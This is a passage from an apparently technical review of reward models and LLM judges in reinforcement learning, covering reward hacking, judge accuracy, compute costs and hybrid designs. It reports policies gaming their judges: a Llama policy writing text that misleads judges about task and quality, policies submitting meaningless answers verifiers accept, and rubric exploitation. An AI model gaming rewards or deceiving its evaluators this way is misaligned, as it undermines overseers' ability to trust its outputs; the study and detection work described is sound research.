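| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falling |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Falling |
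| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Falling |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

*Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha × 100, where 100 is perfect agreement.*

Every policy eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it. When policies were trained with non-reasoning judges of any size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell, as in the curves from 2022. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. When policies were trained with judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning, their gold-judge scores kept rising. A judge's agreement with the gold judge didn't predict whether the scores would fall, since the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with it more closely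 than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did.

The gold judge's scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. By step 1,100, a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had stopped doing what users asked. In all of the more than 100 examples that the researchers inspected, it instead wrote text that misled the judge about the task and about the quality of the response. The researchers put warnings about this behavior in the gold judge's instructions and rewrote them several times, but the warnings didn't stop it.

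The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of a baseline model 89.6% of the time. The policy was small and was not answering the prompts, yet it scored higher than Gemini 2.5, which got 85.2%. Policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower on this test.

The Meta results therefore show that a gold judge's approval can be worthless as evidence of quality, which is a problem for every experiment that relies on a gold judge. They don't show that reasoning judges produce better policies. The judges may have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses to the policies when they imitated its reasoning. Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone were not trained on that reasoning, and their policies did not score well with the gold judge.

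This could also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about reasoning. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that doesn't reason and found answer-only judges better, while Liu and colleagues at Meta used one that does and found reasoning judges better. In both cases, the judges that worked most like the gold judge did better. The creative writing runs were also shorter, at about 460 steps, which would have been too few for the Llama policy to learn its trick.

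The non-reasoning judges at Meta are the closest match to scalar models in this study, because each scores a response with one number and writes no assessment. Their failure adds to the evidence from 2022 that such rewards break down under long training. It doesn't show that reasoning judges are safer. When a policy trained against a non-reasoning judge fails, its gold scores fall, but people could see the Llama policy's failure only by reading its responses.

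### Judges that have the correct answer

Giving a judge the correct answer should make it much harder to fool, since it only has to decide whether two answers match. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges, usually called verifiers, on mathematics. Programs that compare answers were almost never wrong when they accepted one, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers, so the researchers had a small language model recheck the rejected answers.

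With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in this role, the trained policy averaged 58.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.1% using the program alone. Fine-tuning the verifier raised its precision on the rejected answers from 68% to 73% and the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, but made it a worse reward. After about 450 training steps, the rewards surged without a similar improvement in the scores from GPT-4o, which was used as a check. The policy had learned to submit meaningless answers that the verifier accepted, and its accuracy collapsed. Training with the original verifier ran to the end without this collapse.

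Huang and colleagues then wrote 13 kinds of misleading answers to 471 problems, none of which solved the problem, and measured how often verifiers accepted them. For six representative kinds, two discriminative verifiers accepted at most 1.1% of the answers. Generative verifiers, which reason before they decide, accepted from 0% to 78%, depending on the model and the kind of answer. Fine-tuning raised the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier's average acceptance rate from 18% to 22%.

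"Discriminative" here means that the verifier gives its verdict without reasoning, so the result isn't about scalar models. Both discriminative verifiers had also trained on about 190,000 examples of checking answers, while most of the generative ones had not. One generative model without this training, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted at most 12% of any of the six kinds of wrong answer. The comparison also used a fixed set of wrong answers, and Huang and colleagues' own training run showed that a fixed test can reveal little about what a policy will find.

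A verifier that reasons before deciding can be misled in a way that one that decides immediately cannot. If an answer falsely claims that someone has already checked it, the verifier may repeat the claim in its reasoning and then rely on it.

### How fast a policy fools its judge

Most of these studies count a judge as hacked when its scores diverge from a gold judge's. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, did not need a gold judge because the tasks were grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Wang used GRPO to train policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against a judge that saw the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The judge did not reason before answering, and the reward was computed from the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No".

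| Judge | AUROC before training | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
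| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |

*Results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The arrows run from the start of training to step 150.*

The fooled fraction measures how many of the wrong answers that the judge would once have rejected it now accepts:

fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers accepted at the start and F the share accepted later. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% at first and about 47% later, which gives 0.31/0.84, or 0.37.

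Unlike in the 2022 curves, quality did not rise before it fell. Accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations of policy and judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy improved by 5.4 points, so the judges had limited that policy's improvement. The smaller policy made no clear progress even with the direct reward.

Most of the wrong solutions that Wang describes the judges accepting are fluent and contain ordinary mistakes. In one, every step is right except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. A judge that worked through the sum would have a good chance of catching this, but these judges had no room to do so. The Qwen3-1.7B judge in the mathematics comparison did reason, and it improved a policy of its own size. The models and problems differ too much for this contrast to test the effect of reasoning,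 but it is consistent with the results on fixed benchmarks.

Judges that were more accurate at the start tended to be fooled less. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between a judge's initial AUROC and the fooled fraction was −0.69. The fooled fraction still varied widely between judges of similar size from different families, from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo.

A judge's lead over the policy might also matter, since a strong policy should find a weak judge's mistakes sooner. In one planned comparison, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy. Yet the fooled fraction passed one half after about 26 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90 with the 7-billion-parameter judge. This suggests that a judge's accuracy matters more than its lead, but 12 combinations were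 too few to separate the two effects statistically.

### Policies that satisfy the rubric

Rubrics might leave a policy less room to exploit a judge's general impression. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found two ways a rubric-based reward can rise without the responses getting better. The judge can credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, or the rubric can leave out things that matter.

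One study measured the judge's mistakes by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited in each stretch of 25 steps. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three models reject. For example, if the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and all three models reject criteria with a total weight of 13, the rate is 65%.

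With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge in much the same way as the smaller policy. About a third of the wrongly given credit went to responses that met only part of a criterion, another third to content that was missing or only implied, and the rest to content related to the criterion but different from what it required. The stronger judge made fewer mistakes, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges.

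A better judge did not solve the second problem. On medical questions, the three panel models preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

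The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being accurate or for leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer can mislead. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the other criteria fell slightly. Its responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

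No people compared the responses, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The panel's preference for the original could partly reflect a bias against long answers, but taste is a less likely explanation for the drop in factual correctness.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and compute

gap = average per token of [ln P(response | prompt) − ln P(response | prompt and rubric)]

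The gap is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing around when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A developer could stop training at that point. However, the measure can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, because it uses that same rubric.

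Other researchers are working on earlier detection and on prevention. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant a known bias in a judge so they can tell when a policy begins to exploit it. They use this setup to test an AI agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies from step to step. This can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, such as a penalty for false statements. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses such defects by repairing the rubrics before training begins.

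## Cost, combined designs and what developers use

A scalar model is faster than a judge mainly because it doesn't generate text. It processes all the tokens of a prompt and response in parallel, in one pass through the network. A judge makes the same pass, then generates its critique one token at a time, with another pass for each token, because each token depends on those before it. For models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives times of under 0.1 seconds per task for scalar models and over 10 seconds for generative ones.

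### The time for one training step

Consider a training step in which the policy writes 8 responses to each of 512 prompts, or 4,096 responses in all. Suppose that each copy of the reward model runs on its own hardware and scores one response at a time. The Nvidia figures then give these times:

| Copies of the reward model | Scalar model, at most | Judge, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 minutes | 11.4 hours |
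| 64 | 6.4 seconds | 10.7 minutes |
| 512 | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds |

Real systems do better than this, because one chip can process many responses at once and scoring can start before the policy has finished its last response. The pointwise judge in *IRPM*, for example, took 210 seconds per training step.

The delay matters less the longer the policy takes to generate its responses. If the policy writes short chat replies, a judge that reasons at length can take up most of the training time. If the policy also reasons for thousands of tokens, a judge of the same size roughly doubles the work.

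Judges also take more compute to train. Wang and colleagues used 24 node-hours to train their best scalar model and 512 to train their judge, even though the scalar model had more than twice as many parameters. Each node had eight H100 chips. Training a policy against the judge took another 864 node-hours.

Panels of judges use much more compute than a single judge. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes judges that first assess a piece of reasoning separately and can then debate it. The jury used about 7.6 times as many tokens as a single judge and made 10.9 times as many model calls. The debate turns happen one after another, and their number is unknown, so the method may be too slow for training in which a policy learns from responses it has just written.

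Another approach is to shorten the reasoning. At each reasoning step, the judge in *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) feeds a weighted mixture of the most likely tokens into the next step instead of picking one. It then writes the verdict in ordinary text. Each reasoning step takes about as long as an ordinary one, so the method can save time only by using fewer steps.

### Comparisons at equal compute

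A judge that is more accurate per response may still be a poor use of limited computation, since the same computation could produce more responses to choose from. Two studies measured this trade-off for reasoning problems, where a model writes many solutions and the system picks one answer. The simplest way to pick is majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no reward model.

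Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority voting with GenRM, the judge that writes a check and then gives the probability of "Yes". In their main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions and a fine-tuned copy checked them. They allowed each check to be twice as long as a solution, so the cost of S solutions with V checks each, in units of one solution, is

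cost = S × (1 + 2V)

Four solutions with 32 checks each take as much computation as 260 solutions with no checks. The judge beat voting when both used the same number of solutions, but it needed up to 8 times as much computation to match voting and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so the judge was worth using only for developers with computation to spare. It helped most on the hardest problems, where the most common answer is more often wrong.

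Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, added a scalar model to the comparison. They trained one with 1.5 billion parameters, using the Bradley–Terry loss on correct and incorrect solutions. The judge was Heimdall, which has 32 billion parameters and reasons at length. For 32 solutions to a problem from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the costs on one H100 chip were:

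| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Writing the 32 solutions | 1,434 seconds |
| Scoring them with the scalar model | 1.66 seconds |
| Checking each solution twice with the judge | 3,424 seconds |

Much of this gap comes from the difference in model size. Checking every solution once with the judge took nearly 76 times as many arithmetic operations as scoring them with the scalar model. The judge has about 21 times as many parameters, so the remaining factor of 3 or 4 comes from writing out its evaluations. Writing increases the running time more than the operation count, because producing tokens one by one leaves much of the chip idle.

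Used alone, the scalar model was worse than voting. The highest-scoring of 32 solutions was right on 60.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 66.6% for the most common answer. With so many candidates, there is a good chance that a wrong one gets a very high score. Montgomery and colleagues therefore combined the two signals. One of their methods groups the solutions by final answer and picks the answer with the highest value of

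mean score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

where N is the total number of solutions and n is the number that reached this answer. Suppose that 20 of 32 solutions reach one answer with a mean score of 0.60, and a single solution reaches another with a score of 0.95. The common answer loses 0.08 and the rare one loses 0.87, so the common answer wins easily. This method got 69.1% of the problems right.

When the time budget covered both writing and checking solutions, the combined method beat the judge by 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes per problem and by 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. The judge overtook it at about 22.5 minutes. The crossover point depends on the hardware, the problems and the judge, and a judge closer in size to the scalar model would probably overtake the combined method sooner.

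Both studies are about choosing an answer for a user, so their results are less informative about training. Majority voting requires answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most chat. A policy in training also needs a reward for every response, including the bad ones. Time spent on judging could still go to more responses or more training steps instead, but neither study measured this trade-off for policy training.

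### Reasoning only when the fast answer is uncertain

If a scalar model ranks most easy pairs correctly, a developer can use the generative judge only for the rest. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes such a system. In each training batch, the policy generated four responses to each of 256 prompts, which makes 1,536 pairs. The system used a scalar model for most pairs and sent those where the model was uncertain, between 6% and 18% depending on the setting, to DeepSeek-R1. The judge therefore received at most 276 requests per batch instead of 1,536. At the service's limit of 200 requests a minute, 276 requests can be sent in less than a minute and a half.

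*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a fast step and a slow step in one model. In the fast step, the model reads two responses, and the system compares the probabilities that the next token is "A" or "B". Training for this step uses the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a penalty for giving probability to any other token. In the slow step, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model reasons before giving a verdict. This step is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one.

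Two measures decide whether the model needs to reason. The first is the gap between the two verdicts:

|P(A) − P(B)|

The second measure is the average of −ln P over the 20 most likely tokens other than A and B. A low value means that the model is assigning more probability to irrelevant tokens. The model reasons only if both measures fall below their thresholds. Wu and colleagues set each threshold at the measure's average value for training pairs that the fast step had judged correctly.

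| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast step only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Slow step only | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Combined | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

*Accuracy in percent. All four models have 8 billion parameters.*

The combined model kept the accuracy of full reasoning and used 22.5% fewer tokens on average. The time per pair fell from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds. These savings are modest, even though the fast step takes only 0.12 seconds, because the model still reasoned about 61% of the pairs. It saved 39% of tokens on RewardBench, where many pairs are easy, but only 6% on JudgeBench.

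The last row of the table weakens the case for the combined design, because an ordinary scalar model from the same Qwen3 family came within about a point of the combined model's average without reasoning. But the scalar model was trained on 26 million preference pairs, compared with 20,000 for the combined model, so reasoning may be cheaper for a developer without a large dataset. The combined model also scored clearly higher on RM-Bench.

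On JudgeBench, the fast step was right on 64.5% of pairs, the slow step on 72.1%, and at least one of the two on 90.3%. Wu and colleagues see room for better routing because of the last figure, but it is close to the 90.1% (1 − 0.355 × 0.279) expected if the two steps' mistakes were unrelated. It therefore doesn't show that any signal could reveal which step to trust.

Routing also can't catch an error that the fast step makes confidently. Of 14,632 judgments, 64 (0.44%) were confident mistakes that reasoning would have corrected. A policy in training could make such mistakes much more common. The model also only compares pairs of responses, so policy training needs a further step to turn its verdicts into scores.

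### Answering one stated question

The method in *RLBFF*, short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, tells a scalar model which quality to assess, so the model doesn't have to infer this from preference labels. The model reads a prompt, a response and a principle such as "clarity of expression", and its score is

reward = ln P("Yes") − ln P("No")

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1, the reward is about 2.2. Wang and colleagues call this a scalar model because it needs only one token of computation, although the number comes from the ordinary vocabulary layer. It works like the version of GenRM that doesn't write a check, except that the question can change.

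The training data come from written comments in which up to three people described the strengths and weaknesses of each response. A DeepSeek model extracted principles from each comment, along with a supporting quotation and a verdict on whether the response satisfied each principle. The researchers discarded the "partially" verdicts, then kept a principle only if the other annotators had mentioned something very similar. These filters cut the number of principles from 1.2 million to about 100,000, and merging those with the same meaning left 33,000.

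They also trained a judge that reasons about the principle before answering "Yes" or "No", and trained a Bradley–Terry model on similar data. For a third test, they built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 response pairs in which three people had agreed that only one response satisfied a given principle.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scalar model | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
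| Principle model, one token | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Same, always asked about accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 | – |
| Principle judge, with reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

The one-token model scored 80.5% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, compared with 64.2% for the Bradley–Terry model. Naming the quality to assess evidently makes a scalar model much less sensitive to misleading style. The gain on JudgeBench is less certain, because the researchers chose a different principle for each category of question. For the reasoning questions they used "ethical compliance", which has little to do with logic puzzles and may have been chosen only because it scored well. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the model led the Bradley–Terry model by only 2 points. A smaller version, with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, led by about a point on both benchmarks.

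The judge did best where correctness decides the result and worst on PrincipleBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained to solve mathematics and coding problems keep assessing correctness even when the task is to judge whether a response repeats itself.

Training with the judge raised Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2 from 44.0% to 55.6%, while training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it to 47.5%. The researchers tried the one-token model only on a different policy, Llama 3.3 70B, whose score rose from 5.7% to 11.9%. The results therefore don't show how much of the judge's advantage a developer would lose by choosing the one-token model, which is 100 times faster.

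The design makes a scalar score easier to interpret and steer, but someone still has to decide which principle matters for each prompt. The score also comes without an explanation, so a developer can see that a response failed on accuracy but not where the error is.

### A critique written for a scalar output

Critique-out-Loud models write a critique and then produce a number, but nothing in their training makes the critique useful for the number. The model that Lee and colleagues call LatentRM changes this. It has two networks that start as copies of the same Qwen model:

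1. The first network reads the prompt and all the responses, writes criteria and an assessment of each response, and gives each a written score.
2. The second network reads all of this and outputs its own number for each response, using the activation just before the written score.
3. The second network learns to make the known ranking of the responses as probable as possible, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two items.
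4. The first network earns a reward equal to the log probability that the second network gives to the known ranking.

Suppose the first network writes two critiques of the same responses. The second network gives the right ranking a probability of 0.8 after reading the first critique and 0.4 after reading the second. The rewards are −0.22 and −0.92, with a mean of −0.57, so the first critique gets an advantage of 0.35 and the second gets −0.35. Training makes critiques like the first more likely, whatever scores the critiques contain.

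| Model | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Generative judge | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Two networks, separate rewards | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 82.8 | 72.1 |

*Accuracy in percent, for models with the same base network and training data.*

In the third row, the first network was rewarded for the accuracy of its written scores. That version did nearly as well as LatentRM, so most of the benefit comes from basing the scalar output on a critique, and only a little from the new reward. With one run per model, the differences between the last two rows could be noise.

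On PPE Correctness, LatentRM, whose scalar output is conditioned on a critique, beat both the plain scalar model and the judge by at least 6 points. The critique and the activations therefore seem to contain partly different evidence about which answer is right. But the plain scalar model ranked responses more accurately on explicit instructions (64.1% against 55.4%) and on safety questions from the training sources.

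Lee and colleagues also trained a policy with each reward model and had a Qwen model compare the results, correcting for length. The policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained with the scalar model, but only 51.5% against the one trained with the judge. With about 1,000 prompts, 51.5% is within the margin of error of an even split.

LatentRM replaces a judge's coarse written scores with a continuous number and ties the critique to that number. It saves no time, because it generates a full critique and then runs a second network. When the written scores ranked the responses wrongly, the second network often still ranked them correctly. This is good for accuracy, but it means the text and the reward can disagree, so the critique isn't a reliable explanation of the reward.

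### Scalar scores held in place by a rule

Programs that check mathematical answers tend to reject correct ones, while scalar models tend to accept wrong ones. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, measured both on 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to check:

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Accepted answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Program (Math-Verify library) | 38.6 | 96.1 |
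| Program (version in the training software) | 68.4 | 100.0 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of at least 1 | 91.7 | 67.7 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, accepting scores of at least 7 | 62.4 | 78.5 |

*Percentages.*

Their method, HERO, lets the program decide the broad level of the reward and the scalar model decide the details. The program first divides the policy's responses to a problem into accepted and rejected ones. Within each group, the scalar scores are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With u for the rescaled score, the reward is

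rejected: −α + 2αu

accepted: (1 − β) + 2βu

If α and β are both 0.1, two rejected responses with scalar scores of 5 and 2 get rewards of 0.1 and −0.1, while two accepted ones with scores of 3 and 1 get 1.1 and 0.9. The rejected response that scored 5 gets a much lower reward than either accepted response, even though its scalar score is the highest of the four. Accepted responses are guaranteed to get higher rewards than rejected ones only if α + β is less than 1.

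The method matters most when the program gives every response to a problem the same score of 0 or 1. GRPO learns nothing from the problem if those scores are the only rewards, whereas HERO still gives the responses different rewards. HERO also multiplies the reward by a weight between 0.5 and 2, which is larger for problems where the scalar scores vary more.

On problems whose answers are hard to check, the policy trained from Qwen3-4B-Base scored 66.3% with the combined reward, 54.6% with the scalar model's reward alone and 57.1% with the program's reward alone. A language model graded these answers, so the scores also depend on its accuracy.

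HERO limits the damage from overrated wrong answers, but a correct answer that the program rejects still earns less than every accepted one. If the program rejects all the responses, only the scalar model separates them. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would then stretch the small differences between their rewards to full size, however small α is. The division would also cancel the weight for varied scores, because that weight multiplies every reward in the group equally. Both effects depend on how the training handles the division. HERO also needs a reference answer, so it can't be used for essays or ordinary conversation.

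### What developers report

Research papers from DeepSeek, Meta and Nvidia show what these companies have tested, but not necessarily what they use to train their products. Wang and colleagues write that recent general-purpose models with public weights learn from both human feedback and verifiable rewards, and cite the reports on Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Google's Gemma. It is unclear from that description whether the human-feedback part uses a scalar model or a judge. Nvidia has published both kinds of reward model under its Nemotron name.

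The most detailed recent account comes from a smaller developer, Gnani.AI. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, October 2026) describes how the company adapted an Nvidia model to English and eight Indian languages. Reinforcement learning for the released model used only verifiable rewards. These improved its mathematics and science but did not reinforce behaviour they didn't measure, such as answering in the language of the question. When questions in Indian languages asked for a phrase from a passage, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

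The company also trained an unreleased version against a generative judge, so that training could include tasks a program can't check. The judge, built on Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, gives each of two responses a helpfulness score and picks the better one. It scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for an Nvidia judge with 235 billion parameters. Most of the Gemma judge's training examples were pairs in Indian languages labeled by Google's Gemini Flash, and nobody has checked its judgments against the preferences of people who speak those languages.

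To reduce the number of calls to the judge, Raj and colleagues arranged the policy's 16 responses to each prompt in a ring and compared only neighbors. This takes 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair, and each response appears once in first position and once in second. But each response is compared with only two others, so a mediocre response between two bad ones can receive a higher reward than a good one between two excellent ones.

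#### Gains and losses from the judge

Training against the judge raised the policy's score by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and by 8.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. Its score for following instructions in Indian languages rose by 4.4 points. The policy also produced fewer empty or cut-off responses on most of the tests, which may explain part of these gains.

The losses were larger. On questions that ask for a phrase from a passage, the policy lost between 24 and 38 points of F1, which measures the overlap between its words and the expected answer. It usually still found the answer but put it in a sentence. If the expected answer is "1947" and the response is "India became independent in 1947", only one of five words matches and F1 is 33%. The judge had rewarded conversational replies, and the policy kept giving them on a task that calls for a bare answer.

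The policy became much worse at following translation requests. When asked to translate into English, it used the right script 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%, and often copied the original text instead of translating it. This happened even though the reward included a term for consistent script.

The judge saw the policy's answers but not its reasoning, so its verdicts did not control how long the policy reasoned. When the researchers added a bonus for the shortest reasoning, the average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores kept improving. A bonus for staying near a target length cut reasoning by 60% but lowered scores on AIME problems by more than 25 points. They settled on penalizing only reasoning that exceeded a generous length limit.

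#### Mixing the judge with verifiable rewards

An obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of reward, and Raj and colleagues tried it with 70% of prompts scored by the judge and 30% by programs. The mixture didn't survive training. Their system discards a prompt if all 16 responses get the same reward, since GRPO can't learn from it. For a problem that the policy solves with probability p, the chance of this is

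p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

At p = 0.5 this is almost zero, but at p = 0.95 it is 44%. The judge always ranks one response above the other, so none of its prompts were discarded, while 35% to 49% of the program-scored prompts were. The mixture that reached the policy was therefore closer to 80:20. Replacing the discarded prompts also made each step take 2.27 times as long, and the researchers stopped the run after 30 steps. Choosing problems of medium difficulty would have avoided most of the loss. HERO's scalar scores would also address the problem, by separating responses that the program scores the same.

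Distillation from the company's earlier version of the policy, from before it trained against the judge, worked better. The judge-trained policy wrote responses to about 30,000 mathematics and multiple-choice prompts and learned to match the earlier version's probabilities more closely at every token. This recovered 81% of what the policy had lost on six tests, including translation and questions about passages, although the prompts contained neither. The policy kept its whole gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but it lost 2.6 points on IFEval and 4.8 on grade-school mathematics in Indian languages.

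Raj and colleagues report compute only for the released model, whose reinforcement learning took 763 GPU-hours. Without figures for the experimental versions, readers can't tell how much compute the judge added.
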